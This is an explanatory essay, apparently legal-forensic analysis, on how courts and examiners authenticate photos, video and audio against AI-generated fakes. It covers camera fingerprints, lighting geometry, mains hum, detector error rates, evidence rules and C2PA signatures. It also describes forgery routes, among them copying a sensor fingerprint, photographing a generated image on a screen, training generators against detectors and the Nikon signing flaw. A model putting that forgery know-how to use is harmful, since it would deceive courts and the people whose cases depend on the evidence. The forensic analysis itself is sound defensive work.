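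That is far stronger than anything else in this field, but it compares "this camera took the picture" with "another camera did", and does not cover pictures that no camera took. In *Boon or Bane*, Klier and Baier (2026) compared AI-generated pictures with the fingerprints of 22 phones. All 51 test pictures from ChatGPT 5 scored above 60 against every phone, and Firefly's false-match rate was 61%. Nobody had trained these generators to imitate a phone. The false matches came from an anomaly in the corner of the generated pictures, and they disappeared when the researchers used only the centre of each picture. The study was small and the phones were old, but an examiner following the standard procedure would have reported a match each time.

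Video is harder to match to a camera than still pictures are, because compression removes much of the sensor's fingerprint and image stabilisation shifts the frames so that their pixels no longer line up with the sensor's. *Compression Effects and Scene Details on the Source Camera Identification* (2024) presents a method for phone video that selects key frames and removes scene details that contaminate the fingerprint.

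### Copied fingerprints

In 2011 Goljan, Fridrich and Chen showed that someone could estimate a phone's fingerprint from pictures its owner had posted online and add it to an unrelated picture. Geradts (2026) repeated this with simulated sensors in *Evaluating the Robustness of PRNU Source-Camera Attribution to the Fingerprint-Copy Attack*, and the forged pictures reached a PCE of 60 with no visible change. *On the Security and Applicability of Fragile Camera Fingerprints* (2019) notes that too strong a copy makes a picture look suspicious, but evidently a weaker copy can pass.

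The 2011 paper also proposed a defence called the triangle test. A forger copies a camera's fingerprint by averaging the noise in some of its photographs, so the copy contains a little of each photograph's other noise as well as the sensor's pattern. The examiner compares the disputed picture with every photograph the forger might have used. If the same camera took the disputed picture, it should share only the sensor's pattern with those photographs, whereas a forgery resembles its source photographs slightly more closely.

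In Geradts's simulation, the triangle test caught 99% of forgeries at a 1% false-alarm rate. He warns that the thresholds do not carry over to real cases. A conventional statistical cut-off would have flagged 13% of the innocent pictures.

The benchmark also took its innocent pictures from a different camera, so it leaves out the comparison a court would most need. In the lawsuit, the innocent explanation is that the woman's own phone took the video. A genuine video from her phone would also correlate with the phone's other pictures, because they share a sensor, and the benchmark doesn't show how often the test would mistake that correlation for copying.

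The triangle test also requires the photographs the forger used. A stranger who copied a fingerprint from social media probably used pictures the examiner can find, but the woman could have taken new ones for the forgery and deleted them. The fingerprint is therefore good evidence against forgery by an outsider, but much weaker evidence against forgery by the phone's owner. Newer methods that learn to transfer camera traces weaken the statistical link that the triangle test relies on, and Geradts describes an explainable test for them as an open problem.

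### Shadows, reflections and vanishing points

A camera projects a three-dimensional scene onto a flat picture according to geometric rules. If the edges of a table are parallel, their extensions in the picture meet at a single vanishing point. If one lamp lights the scene, lines drawn from each point of a shadow through the point that cast it all meet at the lamp. Lines that join objects to their reflections in a flat mirror also meet at a single point. An examiner can draw these lines and check whether they meet, allowing for lens distortion and error in placing the points.

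Some shadow mistakes are visible without any drawing. *How to Distinguish AI-Generated Images from Authentic Photographs* (2024) shows a runner whose shadow is a thin strip, and a tree whose shadow falls in a different direction from the shadows of three girls nearby.

Farid's *Lighting (In)consistency of Paint by Text* (2022) examined the lighting in pictures from DALL·E 2, a generator with no explicit model of geometry or physics. *Perspective (In)consistency of Paint by Text* (2022) found that shadows and structures in DALL·E 2's pictures were generally consistent within small areas but not across the whole picture. It also said that full consistency might be only a matter of time.

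*Shedding Light* (Giroux, Hilliard and colleagues, 2026) tested 16 image models by having them add a plain grey ball to photographs of real rooms where the direction of the light was known, then estimating the direction of the light from the shading on the ball. The median error ranged from about 11 degrees for the best model to 35 for the worst, with no clear improvement over the four years in which the models appeared. Earlier experiments on human vision suggest that people start to notice such errors at about 30 to 40 degrees, so a juror would miss most of them.

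An examiner might miss these lighting errors too. Giroux and colleagues knew the true direction of the light, whereas an examiner with one disputed picture can only check whether the lighting is consistent across its objects. The models did better at this consistency. When they added two balls, the difference in lighting between the balls was typically within 5 degrees of the true difference for 12 of the 16 models. That figure is a median of overestimates and underestimates, which partly cancel, so single pictures can be worse. Still, a picture could pass a consistency test with its light in the wrong place.

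In *Do Image Editing Models Understand Lighting?*, Küchler, Feiden and colleagues (2026) photographed rooms with a lamp on and then off, and asked six editing models to turn one picture into the other. The best models matched the real photographs very closely, although all of them did worse in areas the lamp barely lit. Both benchmarks start from a real photograph, which already has correct perspective. A forger who edits a picture of the actual office also starts with correct perspective, so these results are probably a better guide to the lawsuit than tests of wholly invented scenes.

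Generators can also be trained to follow physical rules. *ControlVP* (2025) reports that even leading generators got vanishing points wrong, and adds a training penalty for edges that don't line up with them. Any rule that an examiner can write as a formula could become a similar penalty. Passing every physical test at once would be much harder than satisfying one formula, because the generator would need something close to a full model of the scene.

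Checking many rules by hand is slow, and software is not yet good at it. Esfahani, Salem and colleagues (2026), in *Do Vision Models Learn Physical Constraints or Rendering Shortcuts?*, made computer-rendered scenes with deliberate errors, such as a missing shadow or an object floating above its support. Models trained to name the type of error scored 64–68% on a measure that combines misses and false alarms.

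More views of a scene give the examiner more to check. *Geometric Inconsistency Localization in Multi-View Image Sets* (2026) points out that generated pictures of the same place can each look plausible but show it with different shapes. If the woman also took photographs in the office that day, or walked around while filming, the man's expert should ask for everything she recorded.

### Voices, rooms and mains hum

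A sound recording contains a voice, the room it was in and sometimes the electricity supply.

The voice itself is the easiest property for a forger to reproduce, because examples of it are all the forger needs. Boato and colleagues report that speech generators leave traces in the sound spectrum, but Cui and colleagues' experiment showed how far training against one detector can weaken another.

The room adds echoes. After each word the sound dies away at a rate that depends on the room's size and on how much its surfaces absorb. Acousticians estimate the time it takes to fall by 60 decibels, to a millionth of its power, with Sabine's formula:

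time in seconds ≈ 0.16 × volume ÷ absorption

An office of 50 cubic metres that absorbs as much sound as 16 square metres of open window has a reverberation time, the time sound takes to fall by 60 decibels, of about half a second. An examiner can measure this in the actual office and compare it with the decay after words in the recording. If the recording sounds as though it was made in a tiled bathroom, anyone who says it was made in the office would have to explain the difference. But the estimate from speech is rough, and phones often suppress echoes.

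A generator can learn to produce plausible echoes from examples, but matching this particular office requires measurements or recordings made there. The woman has access to the office, so she could make them. Playing a synthetic voice through a loudspeaker in the office would also produce the room's own echoes, so matching echoes are weak evidence that a person was speaking.

Examiners check mains hum against an outside record. Alternating current runs at a nominal 60 cycles a second in North America and 50 in Europe, but the actual frequency drifts slightly as supply and demand change. The drift is nearly the same everywhere on a connected grid. A recorder near wiring or appliances may pick up a faint hum that follows this drift. The examiner isolates a narrow band around the mains frequency or a multiple of it, estimates the frequency moment by moment, and looks for the same curve in a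 log of the grid's frequency. London's Metropolitan Police has kept such a log since the mid-2000s.

Checking the electrical hum in a recording could expose genuine footage with a false date, which examining the pixels could not. If a man made a threat three years ago and his partner says he made it last March, the hum should match the earlier date.

However, forty seconds is too short for the examiner to discover when she filmed by searching the log. A year's log has about 31.5 million one-second starting points, and a short, smooth curve would probably fit many of them. Checking one claimed time is more realistic, because there is only one stretch of the log to compare. A clear mismatch would count heavily against her account, and a match would support it somewhat.

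A generator trained only on example recordings would learn to produce a mains hum whose frequency drifts plausibly, but the drift wouldn't match the grid's record for any particular date. Some grid operators publish their frequency data, so a forger could copy the correct drift from there. A log that only the police hold is therefore better evidence than a public one, even if the forger can alter neither. Many genuine recordings have no usable hum because the phone was too far from a source or software removed the low frequencies, so a missing hum is little evidence of forgery.

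### Facts of the scene

Sometimes the best test is to compare the footage with known facts about the place, which requires no signal processing. Suppose a delivery cart knocked a hole in the office wall on March 3, and a contractor's invoice shows the repair on March 20. If the woman says she filmed on March 12, and her footage shows that part of the wall without a hole, either the date or the picture is wrong.

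If the hole is there, the value of the match depends on who could have known about it. A stranger working from old photographs on the company's website would almost certainly have left it out. The woman walked past it every day, and a photograph she took that week would show it without any effort on her part. The likelihood ratio could be in the hundreds if the alternative is a forgery by a stranger, and close to 1 if the alternative is a forgery by her.

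Matching weather is weaker evidence of authenticity than a matching detail that was never public, because a forger can look up the weather. Rain on the window on a day when it rained rules out only a forger who didn't check. A delivery van outside that later turns up in a neighbour's security footage is more useful, because the forger would have had to know about the van and the neighbour has no stake in the case.

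These checks are hard to train against because the answer is different in every case. A developer can train a generator to produce realistic walls, but the training data cannot include a hole that appeared last week. But the examiner has no general error rate to report for these checks, and investigators rather than experts do much of the work.

### A photograph of a screen

Someone could generate a picture of the man holding a knife, display it on a good monitor and photograph the monitor with the woman's phone. The file would have the phone's fingerprint because the phone's sensor took the picture. Its compression history, file structure and time of capture would also be genuine. A camera that digitally signs its pictures would sign this one. The triangle test would not detect the forgery, because nobody copied or imitated these traces.

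The fingerprint result correctly identifies this phone as the source of the picture. The picture is therefore authentic in the sense that a camera recorded it, but it does not show the event. An expert who reports only that the fingerprint matches has told the court nothing about what was in front of the lens.

An examiner can look for signs that a picture was photographed from a screen. The monitor's pixel grid can interfere with the sensor's and produce wavy bands called moiré. A monitor may also reflect the room, flicker, or show dark areas as a glowing grey. These signs vary with the equipment, and a careful photographer can reduce them. Rephotographing a picture also blurs and resamples it. Pandey's detectors lost a lot of accuracy to mild blur or resizing, so rephotographing is bad for tests of the generator's decoder.

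Geometry survives rephotographing better. When a camera photographs a flat screen, straight lines stay straight, apart from lens distortion, and lines that met at a point still meet. If the shadow lines in a generated picture did not meet at a single point, they will not do so in a photograph of it. The physical tests complement the fingerprint test because an image can pass one and fail the other.

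For a video, sound adds a check, since the voice would have to come from a loudspeaker. Other pictures on the phone may be more practical evidence. Most people take several, and an examiner with access to the phone could check whether any taken in the minutes before and after show the man in the office or a desk with a monitor on it.

### When the camera uses AI

Genuine photos can also be hard to authenticate. Modern phones merge several exposures, remove noise, sharpen detail and artificially blur backgrounds, often with AI, before saving a picture. A genuine photo may therefore lack properties that examiners learned to expect, or have others they learned to distrust.

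Iuliani, Fontani and Piva (2020), in *A leak in PRNU based source identification. Questioning fingerprint uniqueness*, warned that camera fingerprints may not be unique. If a phone's software adds the same pattern to every picture, phones of the same model become hard to tell apart. Vázquez-Padín and colleagues found this in several Samsung phones. When they used a fingerprint from one Galaxy S10, most pictures from other phones in the international S9 and S10 series scored above 60. Several mid-range models, including one from 2025, had the same problem. Most of their scores were above 10,000, whether or not the picture came from the fingerprinted phone.

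Making the fingerprint from raw pictures, which skip most of the processing, solved the problem for the S10. That fingerprint produced no false matches at the usual threshold and matched 94% of that phone's pictures. But the examiner needs the phone to take raw pictures, and the mid-range models cannot save them.

Loison and colleagues tried a remedy that works with ordinary pictures. They scored each picture against the candidate phone's fingerprint, then subtracted its average score against other phones of the same model with the same software. The shared pattern raises all these scores, so subtracting the average removes much of its effect. The table gives the share of pictures correctly matched to their phone at a 5% false-match rate.

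| Phone | Standard score | After subtraction |
|---|---|---|
| iPhone 17 Pro Max, iOS 26.1 | 11.2% | 93.8% |
| iPhone 17 Pro Max, iOS 26.2 | 13.8% | 90.0% |
| Google Pixel 10 Pro XL | 52.5% | 77.5% |
| Google Pixel 10 Pro | 50.8% | 60.0% |
| Samsung Galaxy S25 Ultra, three software versions | 30.0–51.7% | 44.0–70.0% |

For the iPhone with iOS 26.1, the likelihood ratio of a match rises from about 2 to about 19, so the individual fingerprint is evidently still there under the shared pattern. But 19 is far below 98,000, partly because the alternative here is another phone of the same model and partly because 30 phones are too few to measure rare errors. Loison and colleagues say the method isn't ready for casework. It assumes the true phone is among the candidates, and its score changes with the list of candidates.

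An examiner needs exemplars from the same model, software version and shooting mode as the disputed item. A software update can make earlier exemplars misleading even if the disputed item is genuine.

Courts have had to consider how much software processing a recording can contain. In the 2021 trial of Kyle Rittenhouse in Wisconsin, the defence objected to enlarging a drone video on an iPad because the zoom function might create new pixels. According to Quinn Emanuel's *Adapting the Rules of Evidence for the Age of AI*, the judge gave the prosecution minutes to find an expert who could explain the function, and the prosecution could not find one.

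In *State v. Puloka* (2024), a Washington State case about a nightclub shooting, the defence offered a bystander's phone video that it had enhanced with a commercial program, Topaz Video Enhance AI. The court excluded the enhanced version because the defence had not shown that forensic video specialists accepted the method or that the program was reliable. The judge also objected that the program used "opaque methods to represent what the AI model 'thinks' should be shown", and found that the result might unfairly sway the jury.

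Quinn Emanuel, a law firm, considers the court's ruling unduly demanding because it applied several evidentiary standards at once. The outcome still seems right. The bystander's original recording existed, so the enhancement could only make existing detail easier to see or add detail the camera had not captured, and nobody could tell the jury which details had been added.

The judge's objection to opaque methods would be harder to apply to the woman's video. Her phone may have sharpened the man's face with a model that nobody outside the manufacturer can inspect, and there may be no earlier version to use instead. If courts excluded every recording of that kind, they would lose most phone video. They could ask a narrower question, whether the AI could have changed the detail in dispute. Sharper fabric on the man's jacket wouldn't matter, but it would matter if the software had turned a blurred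 object in his hand into a knife. An examiner could investigate by filming a phone, a pen and a knife with the same handset, at the same distance and in the same light, and checking whether each object still looks like itself in the footage.

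## How accurate examination is now

Many recordings offered in court never reach a forensic examiner. Lawyers, a judge and perhaps a jury watch or listen to them, and recent tests suggest that these people are poor at telling genuine recordings from generated ones.

### Judges, lawyers and jurors

Henry Zhuhao Wang, Gino Cerrone and Justin Sevier asked 1,783 adults, including judges, lawyers and law students, to classify 28 images, videos, audio clips and text passages as authentic or AI-generated. According to Legal Theory Blog's *Wang, Cerrone & Sevier on the Authentication Illusion* (2026), participants did slightly worse than chance overall. They performed at chance on images and audio and below chance on video and text. Participants with legal training did no better than those without it.

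With so many participants, the average for these 28 items is precise, but other items might produce a different average. A few odd-looking genuine clips could pull a score below 50%. Participants were too quick to accept fake images and audio, and too quick to dismiss genuine video and text. If jurors are as suspicious of genuine video, the woman in the lawsuit could lose even with a genuine recording.

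In *Can You Trust What You See?*, Tan, Cinar and Benyekhlef (2026) tested the kind of photographs people submit in small civil disputes, such as pictures of dented cars, spoiled food and receipts. They collected 200 genuine photographs, had a language model describe each one, and gave the descriptions to six image generators, which produced 1,200 fakes. 136 people without forensic training each judged 20 images, half of them genuine.

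Excluding the 5% of answers that were "unsure", participants were right 64.8% of the time. They correctly identified 64.2% of the genuine photographs and 65.4% of the fakes. A verdict of "genuine" therefore had a likelihood ratio of about 1.9 and a verdict of "fake" about 1.8, both just short of "weak support" on ENFSI's scale.

Participants did worst on receipts, rejecting 51.3% of the genuine ones. They often pointed to creases or warping, which real receipts have because shops print them on thin thermal paper. People who don't know how much genuine items vary will mistake ordinary flaws for signs of forgery.

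The two studies differ on whether confidence predicts accuracy. Wang and colleagues found that it was of little use, and their participants were most confident about the medium they judged least accurately. In Tan and colleagues' study, accuracy rose from about 30% for low-confidence answers to 82% for the most confident ones. Perhaps people have some sense of which photographs they can judge, but not of which kinds of media. Either way, a juror has little reason to feel certain about the phone video.

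### Training and expertise

People can learn to recognise generated faces. In a study published in June 2026, researchers at the Australian National University had 45 people sort real faces from generated ones, then complete six training blocks of 96 tasks each. In each task, participants learned whether a face was real and rated it on a quality such as symmetry or memorability. *Scientists Think This Is the Best Way to Detect AI Slop Imagery* (Yildirim, 2026) reports that average accuracy "nearly doubled" after training and that the best participants came close to perfect. Because accuracy can't exceed 100%, the average can't have started much above 50%.

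The training works because generators tend to produce faces close to the average of the faces they learned from. Generated faces look more symmetrical, better proportioned and more attractive than real ones, but less expressive, distinctive and memorable. These differences would probably not help with the phone video, because a deepfake of the man would copy his face rather than an average one. A developer could also reward a generator for making faces more distinctive.

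None of these results measures how often forensic examiners err. Tan and colleagues warn against applying their figures to examiners, judges or jurors. They also stopped participants from zooming in and gave them no case file, whereas an examiner would have the file itself and plenty of time. Handwriting examiners beat laypeople partly by declining to answer when a sample was inadequate, and media examiners may do the same. To measure examiners' error rate, researchers would have to give them recordings of known origin and count their mistakes.

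Hany Farid, the digital forensics specialist who tested DALL·E 2's shadows and perspective, has begun to fail his own tests of telling real media from generated media, according to a *New York Times* profile summarised in PYMNTS's *Deepfakes Leave Digital Forensics Expert Doubting His Abilities* (2026). "I feel like I'm going blind," he said. Here & Now's *He's trained in spotting deepfakes* (2026) reports that deepfakes are also evading tools he created.

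Yet Farid told a class at Berkeley that he was still confident in his abilities. He worried that each investigation takes time, while a fake can win over the public within 20 minutes. These remarks are consistent if he can no longer judge at a glance but can still investigate. A court can wait months for an analysis, so cost matters more to it than speed. However, his confidence doesn't measure how often he is wrong, and handwriting examiners who wrongly declared a match had usually rated the comparison as easy.

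### What the tools catch

Tan and colleagues gave the same images to four general-purpose AI models that can read pictures: GPT-5.1, Gemini 3 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash and Qwen3-VL. They also tried three specialised detectors, and ViT-Det did best of the three. The table shows the share of images that each classified as fake.

| Source of the images | People | Four general-purpose models, average | ViT-Det |
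|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-Image-Plus | 93.0% | 97.6% | 14.5% |
| Hunyuan-Image-3.0 | 83.1% | 86.4% | 10.5% |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash-Image | 62.4% | 40.3% | 8.0% |
| GPT-Image-1.5 | 52.5% | 14.8% | 7.5% |
| Flux-2-Max | 51.0% | 19.8% | 4.0% |
| Gemini-3-Pro-Image | 48.5% | 5.9% | 11.0% |
| Genuine photographs | 35.8% | 0% | 2.5% or less |

People called 48.5% of Gemini-3-Pro-Image's images fake, compared with 35.8% of genuine photographs. They were therefore about 1.4 times as likely to call a generated image fake as a genuine one. Tan and colleagues describe the 48.5% as no better than chance, which is slightly too harsh, though a ratio of 1.4 is hardly useful to a court.

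The general-purpose models made no false alarms, so their verdict of "fake" is fairly strong evidence. With only 200 genuine photographs, though, the true false-alarm rate could be as high as about 1.5%. A verdict of "genuine" is much weaker evidence. For images from Gemini-3-Pro-Image, its ratio was 1 ÷ 0.941, or about 1.06. This matches the invented figure used earlier for a generator trained to pass a test, although this experiment involved no targeted training.

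Part of the problem is the threshold at which the models call an image fake. When Tan and colleagues combined each model's verdicts and confidence ratings into a single score, Gemini 3 Flash ranked a fake as more suspicious than a genuine photograph 81% of the time, compared with 69% for people. A lower threshold would catch more fakes but also produce false alarms.

The specialised detectors did far worse. UnivFD caught none of the 1,200 fakes and CNNDetect caught 1.2%. CNNDetect dates from 2020 and UnivFD from 2023, so these results show what a court can expect from an old detector, not from the best current ones.

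*FACT* (Chen, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tested five detectors, most of them newer, on six recent generators. Half the images were real, so guessing would score 50%. Accuracy ranged from 35% to 100%. One detector, SDAIE, scored 100% on the set for the generator Z-Image Turbo and 36% on the set for GPT-Image-1. Another, Veritas, scored 35% and 76% on the same two sets. A detector that scores 35% is usually wrong. An examiner who knew which generator the woman allegedly used could choose the right detector, but the man probably can't name it.

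Chen and colleagues built a model that chooses among 13 forensic tools for each image and stops when it has enough evidence. It was 82.4% accurate on images from nine generator families that were not in its training data. If its false alarm and miss rates are equal, a verdict of real or fake has a likelihood ratio of about 4.7, which is weak support. The same system scored 98.8% on a public benchmark from 2023, so an expert could truthfully describe it as either 82% or 99% accurate.

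Having many tools also lets a party pick a favourable result. If five detectors each give false alarms on 5% of genuine items, and they err independently, about 23% of genuine items will set off at least one. The man's lawyer could run all five and show the court only the one that flagged the video as fake. An expert should therefore have to disclose every tool that anyone ran on the item.

Detectors tend to make the same mistakes, so agreement among them is weaker evidence than it seems. In Tan and colleagues' study, all four general-purpose models missed the same 38.8% of the fakes, about four times the share expected if their errors were independent. People's mistakes overlapped less with the models', so combining human and model judgments would help somewhat. But most of the people and most of the models were wrong on 15.2% of the images.

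### Benchmarks that give away the answer

Some published scores are too high because the real and fake images in a benchmark differ in ways unrelated to AI generation. Pandey found that every real image in Chameleon, a benchmark of pictures from the web, is exactly 500 pixels wide, while only one of its 11,170 generated images is. A detector that checked only the width would flag no real images and miss one fake. In GenImage, another widely used benchmark, the real images are JPEG files and the fakes are PNG files. A neural network can learn a clue like this without its developer noticing, and the clue would be useless on a disputed photograph.

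How researchers remove such clues also affects the results. In a third benchmark, Synthbuster, the camera photographs are much larger than most of the generated images, so Pandey reduced the photographs to match. The new detector beat a rival by 4.4 percentage points when Pandey shrank the photographs, but trailed it by 9.7 points when Pandey cropped them. Neither method is neutral, because shrinking alters fine detail and cropping leaves out most of the scene.

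Tan and colleagues' images may also contain a clue. Three of their generators produced square pictures, and the researchers cut the bottom 8% off pictures from a fourth to remove a watermark. If the genuine photographs had different shapes, participants could have used shape to spot some of the fakes, and their real ability would be even lower than their scores. They can't have relied on shape much, because two of the three square-picture generators were among the hardest to detect.

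A lawyer cross-examining a detector expert should ask how the real and fake items in the validation study differed, other than in origin. NIST runs an evaluation programme in which some teams submit generators and others submit detectors. This avoids a common weakness of developers' own tests, where the team that built the detector also chooses the fakes.

### A tool built for courts

In Canada, a team co-directed by Maura Grossman, a computer science professor at the University of Waterloo, is building a free, open-source tool to help courts recognise AI-generated evidence. It combines several leading algorithms, which vote on each item. The Canadian Press' *Building tool to help courts spot AI-generated evidence is ‘challenging’* (2026) reports that Grossman has tried it on two real disputes, and neither time did the algorithms agree enough to be useful. The two-year project is about halfway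 through, and two attempts are too few to estimate an error rate, but they show that a tool that seems effective in the laboratory can fail on the material parties bring to court.

Grossman partly blames compression and lost originals. Social media sites also usually remove the data that cameras attach to pictures. How much this matters depends on what a detector measures. Resizing or mild blurring badly weakened Pandey's detectors, which look for decoder traces, but lowered the score of a detector that relies more on a picture's content by at most 8 points. A developer of tools for courts might therefore prefer a detector that scores lower on clean files if its score drops less on damaged ones.

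The algorithms in Grossman's tool failed to agree, but a unanimous wrong answer would have been worse. That could have happened if the algorithms share weaknesses, as the models in Tan and colleagues' study did. A tool that reports no result at least leaves a court no worse informed than before. Grossman no longer expects one tool to be enough, and told The Canadian Press that somebody would still have to testify and explain the conclusion.

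### A thousand contested items

Even a good detector can produce mostly false accusations if fakes are rare. Suppose parties contest 1,000 recordings, of which 20 are fake, and a detector gives false alarms on 5% of genuine recordings. It will flag 49 of the 980 genuine ones, however many fakes it catches. The table compares the detector's results when it catches 95% of the fakes with its results after generators have adapted and it catches only 20%.

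| | Catches 95% of fakes | Catches 20% of fakes |
|---|---|---|
| Fakes flagged | 19 | 4 |
| Genuine items flagged | 49 | 49 |
| Share of flags that are correct | 28% | 8% |
| Fakes that pass | 1 | 16 |
| Share of passed items that are genuine | 99.9% | 98.3% |

In this example, a flagged video is 28% likely to be fake, even though the detector catches 95% of fakes and wrongly flags only 5% of genuine videos. Many jurors who heard those two rates would probably think the video was 95% likely to be fake. The flag is still evidence, since it raised the probability from 2%, but the man would need other evidence as well.

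Once generators have adapted, a pass is almost no evidence that a recording is genuine. Each recording had a 98% chance of being genuine before the test, and passing raises that to only 98.3%. An expert could truthfully testify that more than 98% of the recordings the detector passes are genuine, but that figure is high almost entirely because fakes are rare. The jury would learn more from hearing that 95% of genuine recordings pass and 80% of fakes do, so a genuine recording is about 1.2 times as likely to pass as a fake.

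These results depend heavily on the number of fakes. If 500 of the 1,000 items were fake, 95% of the first detector's flags would be correct. After generators adapted, 80% would still be correct, but a pass would raise the chance that an item was genuine only from 50% to 54%. Courts do not know which example is closer to reality. Only 15 of 931 judges surveyed had faced a deepfake challenge, according to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Warns Courts May Have No Reliable Way to Spot AI Deepfake* (2026). But some of those challenges may have been unfounded, and the survey could not count fakes that nobody challenged.

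### Why error rates go out of date

The share of fakes that a detector misses can rise even if nobody alters the detector, because generators change. A developer may have used the detector as a training signal or simply released a better generator. Tan and colleagues expect their own figures to change within weeks as new models appear.

A detector's miss rate and false alarm rate go out of date for different reasons. A new generator affects only misses, which is why the detector in the table kept flagging 49 genuine items. False alarms depend on the genuine recordings, so they can rise when a phone maker changes its image processing or a messaging app compresses files more heavily. An expert who tests a detector on new fakes but old genuine photographs has updated only its miss rate.

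In a lawsuit, the relevant generators are those that were available when the disputed item appeared. If the woman files her video in 2027, an expert preparing for a 2029 trial could make fakes with generators from 2027, put them through the same messaging app, and test the detector on them. If the detector caught all of 60 independent fakes, the expert could be about 95% confident that it misses fewer than 5% of fakes of that kind. To show with the same confidence that it wrongly flags fewer than 1% of genuine recordings, the expert would need to test it on about 300 of them without an error.

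That amount of work is reasonable for a large lawsuit but probably not for a dispute over a damaged sofa. The results also apply only to generators the expert could obtain, not to a private one trained against this detector.

### Detectors under Rules 702 and 707

Since *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals* (1993), federal judges have treated a method's known or potential error rate as one sign of whether it is reliable. Under Rule 702, an error rate measured on old fakes is weak support for an expert's opinion about a new one, so a judge should ask whether the validation study used generators and file compression similar to those in the case.

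The law is less clear if no expert testifies. Suppose the woman uploads her video to a detection website and offers a printout reading "97% likely real". In his report on the committee's May 2026 meeting, Furman explains that Rule 702 does not clearly apply when a party offers AI output directly, or through a witness who merely "pressed the button". Draft Rule 707 would apply Rule 702's reliability requirements to the printout.

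The committee published a first version for comment in August 2025. Some commentators thought an expert should always have to explain the AI system, while others thought good validation studies could be enough. The revised draft ordinarily requires an expert, but lets the judge accept other proof in exceptional circumstances. The draft note gives the example of "convincing validation tests and objective studies indicating a low rate of error".

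The note also tells judges to consider whether anyone has validated the system in circumstances similar enough to those of the case, whether its training data are representative, and whether independent evaluators and the opposing party have access to it. These are good questions to ask about a detector. CNNDetect would fail on similarity alone if someone offered its result for a 2026 image as evidence. Open access would also help developers train generators to evade the detector, but the note suggests research licences, which could limit who runs it and how often.

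It is uncertain whether the draft will become a rule. In May the committee decided not to publish the revised version and to consult technology experts first. According to LCJ's *Suggested Topics and Questions for Consideration by the Advisory Committee*, the committee scheduled a symposium for October 2026 on whether the rule is needed. Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* describes officials as "inching toward mothballing" the AI project.

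If judges do apply the draft, they should not accept a single figure as the "rate of error", because a party could produce a low one by choosing a collection with few fakes. GPT-5.1 was 41.9% accurate on Tan and colleagues' images, six-sevenths of which were fake. If it misjudged real and fake images at the same rates in a collection that was only 2% fake, it would be 98.6% accurate while still missing two-thirds of the fakes.

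Judges should also rule separately on whether to admit a detector's flags and its passes. The adapted detector in the table has a ratio of 4 for a flag and about 1.2 for a pass. A judge could reasonably admit the flag, with an explanation of how often it is wrong, and exclude the pass because it hardly helps the jury and sounds much more reassuring than it is. The man could then use a flag from this detector to challenge the video, but the woman could not use a pass to support it.

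## Evidence of where a file came from

A pass from a detector barely helps the woman, so she may do better to show how the video got from her phone to the court. Provenance is the record of where an item came from and what was done to it. Some of that record is outside the file, in a company's logs or a colleague's memory, where training a generator cannot affect it. Part of the record can also be stored in the file as a digital signature.

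A signature is a property of the file, as sensor noise is, but a developer couldn't train a generator to forge one from examples. A valid signature depends on the exact contents of one file and on a private key, a secret number that doesn't appear in the file. A generator trained on a million signed photographs could produce long strings of random-looking digits that resemble signatures, but they would fail the check.

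The standard for signed media from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA) accepts RSA as one of its signature methods. Suppose, using small numbers, that a camera reduces a photograph to the number 4, its private key is 7, and its public key is the pair 3 and 33. To sign, the camera raises 4 to the power 7, divides by 33 and keeps the remainder, 16. Anyone can check this signature by raising 16 to the power 3 and dividing by 33, which leaves a remainder of 4. If someone alters the photograph so that it reduces to 5, the signature still gives 4, so the check fails.

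Anyone who can factor 33 into 3 × 11 can work out this private key. The standard therefore requires RSA keys built on a number of at least 2,048 bits (about 617 digits), which is too large for any published method to factor in practice.

Checking a signature also gives a forger nothing to learn from. A discriminator's score shows whether a fake is getting closer to passing, but a signature with one wrong digit fails in the same way as a random one. To get a valid signature on a fake, a forger has to steal a key or get a camera to sign something it didn't record. The likelihood ratio of a valid signature therefore depends on how often forgers manage either, which depends on how secure the camera is.

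### Signed capture, step by step

C2PA (2025) describes itself as a collaboration of more than 300 organisations, institutions and individuals. Its name for the signed record attached to a file is a Content Credential. If the woman's phone followed the standard, the process would go roughly like this:

1. The phone records the video and computes a hash, a short number calculated from the file's data. Changing one pixel produces a completely different hash.
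2. It writes a set of statements about the file, such as the device used, the place, and the fact that the device created the file. The hash goes in too, and ties the statements to this video.
3. It signs the whole record with its private key.
4. It attaches a certificate, in which a certificate authority vouches for whose key this is. Another authority may vouch for the first, and the chain should end at one on C2PA's list of trusted authorities.
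5. If the phone is online, it can get a time stamp from an independent service, which shows that the signed file existed by then.
6. If she later trims the video in a program that supports the standard, the program records the edit, names the earlier version as the new file's parent, and signs the new record with its own key.
7. Anyone who receives the file can use software to recompute the hash, check the signature, follow the certificates to the trusted list, and find out whether the issuer has revoked any of them.

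The edit history includes only changes recorded by software that follows the C2PA standard. If someone trims a video in a program that ignores the standard, the hash no longer matches and the check fails. If another program then signs the trimmed file, the new record is valid but doesn't mention the missing minutes. C2PA accepts that provenance is not always complete, and says people can still trust such a file based on who signed it last.

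### What a valid signature proves

A valid signature proves that someone or something with access to the private key signed this record, and that the parts of the file covered by the hash have not changed since. If the certificates trace back to an authority on the trusted list, that authority has also vouched for the key's owner. A valid signature does not show that the statements in the record are true, and C2PA says its credentials are not a judgment on that.

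The specification also defines "authenticity" as a set of facts that software can verify have not been tampered with. Courts use the word more broadly, so an expert who testifies that a file is "authentic under C2PA" could easily mislead a jury.

In the lawsuit, a valid signature would support the claim that nobody altered the video after signing. It would also support the claim that a camera recorded the video, if the phone signs only what its camera records. It would not show that the man made a real threat, because a comedy sketch for the office party or a photograph of a screen could also have a valid signature.

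An independent time stamp shows that a file existed by a certain time, but not how long before then it was made. If the woman had a recording of an old quarrel stamped last March, the stamp would be accurate but would not be evidence that the quarrel happened in March. The standard also lets a device without access to a trusted clock record its own time of signing, which is only as reliable as the device.

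### Cameras that signed fakes

Nikon launched a C2PA signing service for its Z6III camera in August 2025. The photographer Adam Horshack soon found a flaw that let the camera sign pictures it had not taken. According to PetaPixel's *Nikon Can't Fully Solve the Z6 III's C2PA Problems Alone* (2025), he first got a valid signature on a picture from an uncertified camera, then on an AI-generated picture of a pug flying an airliner. Nikon confirmed the problem eight days after the launch, suspended the service and revoked all the certificates it had issued.

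Horshack's pug picture still passed in common checking tools because they did not check for revoked certificates unless the user turned that check on. When he did, the picture failed. An expert who reports that a signature is valid should therefore say whether and when the tool checked for revocation.

Revocation also hurt honest photographers. Nikon told its users that credentials from that period could no longer serve as proof of provenance. Someone who had photographed a car crash that week would have lost the signature as evidence, even though the picture was genuine.

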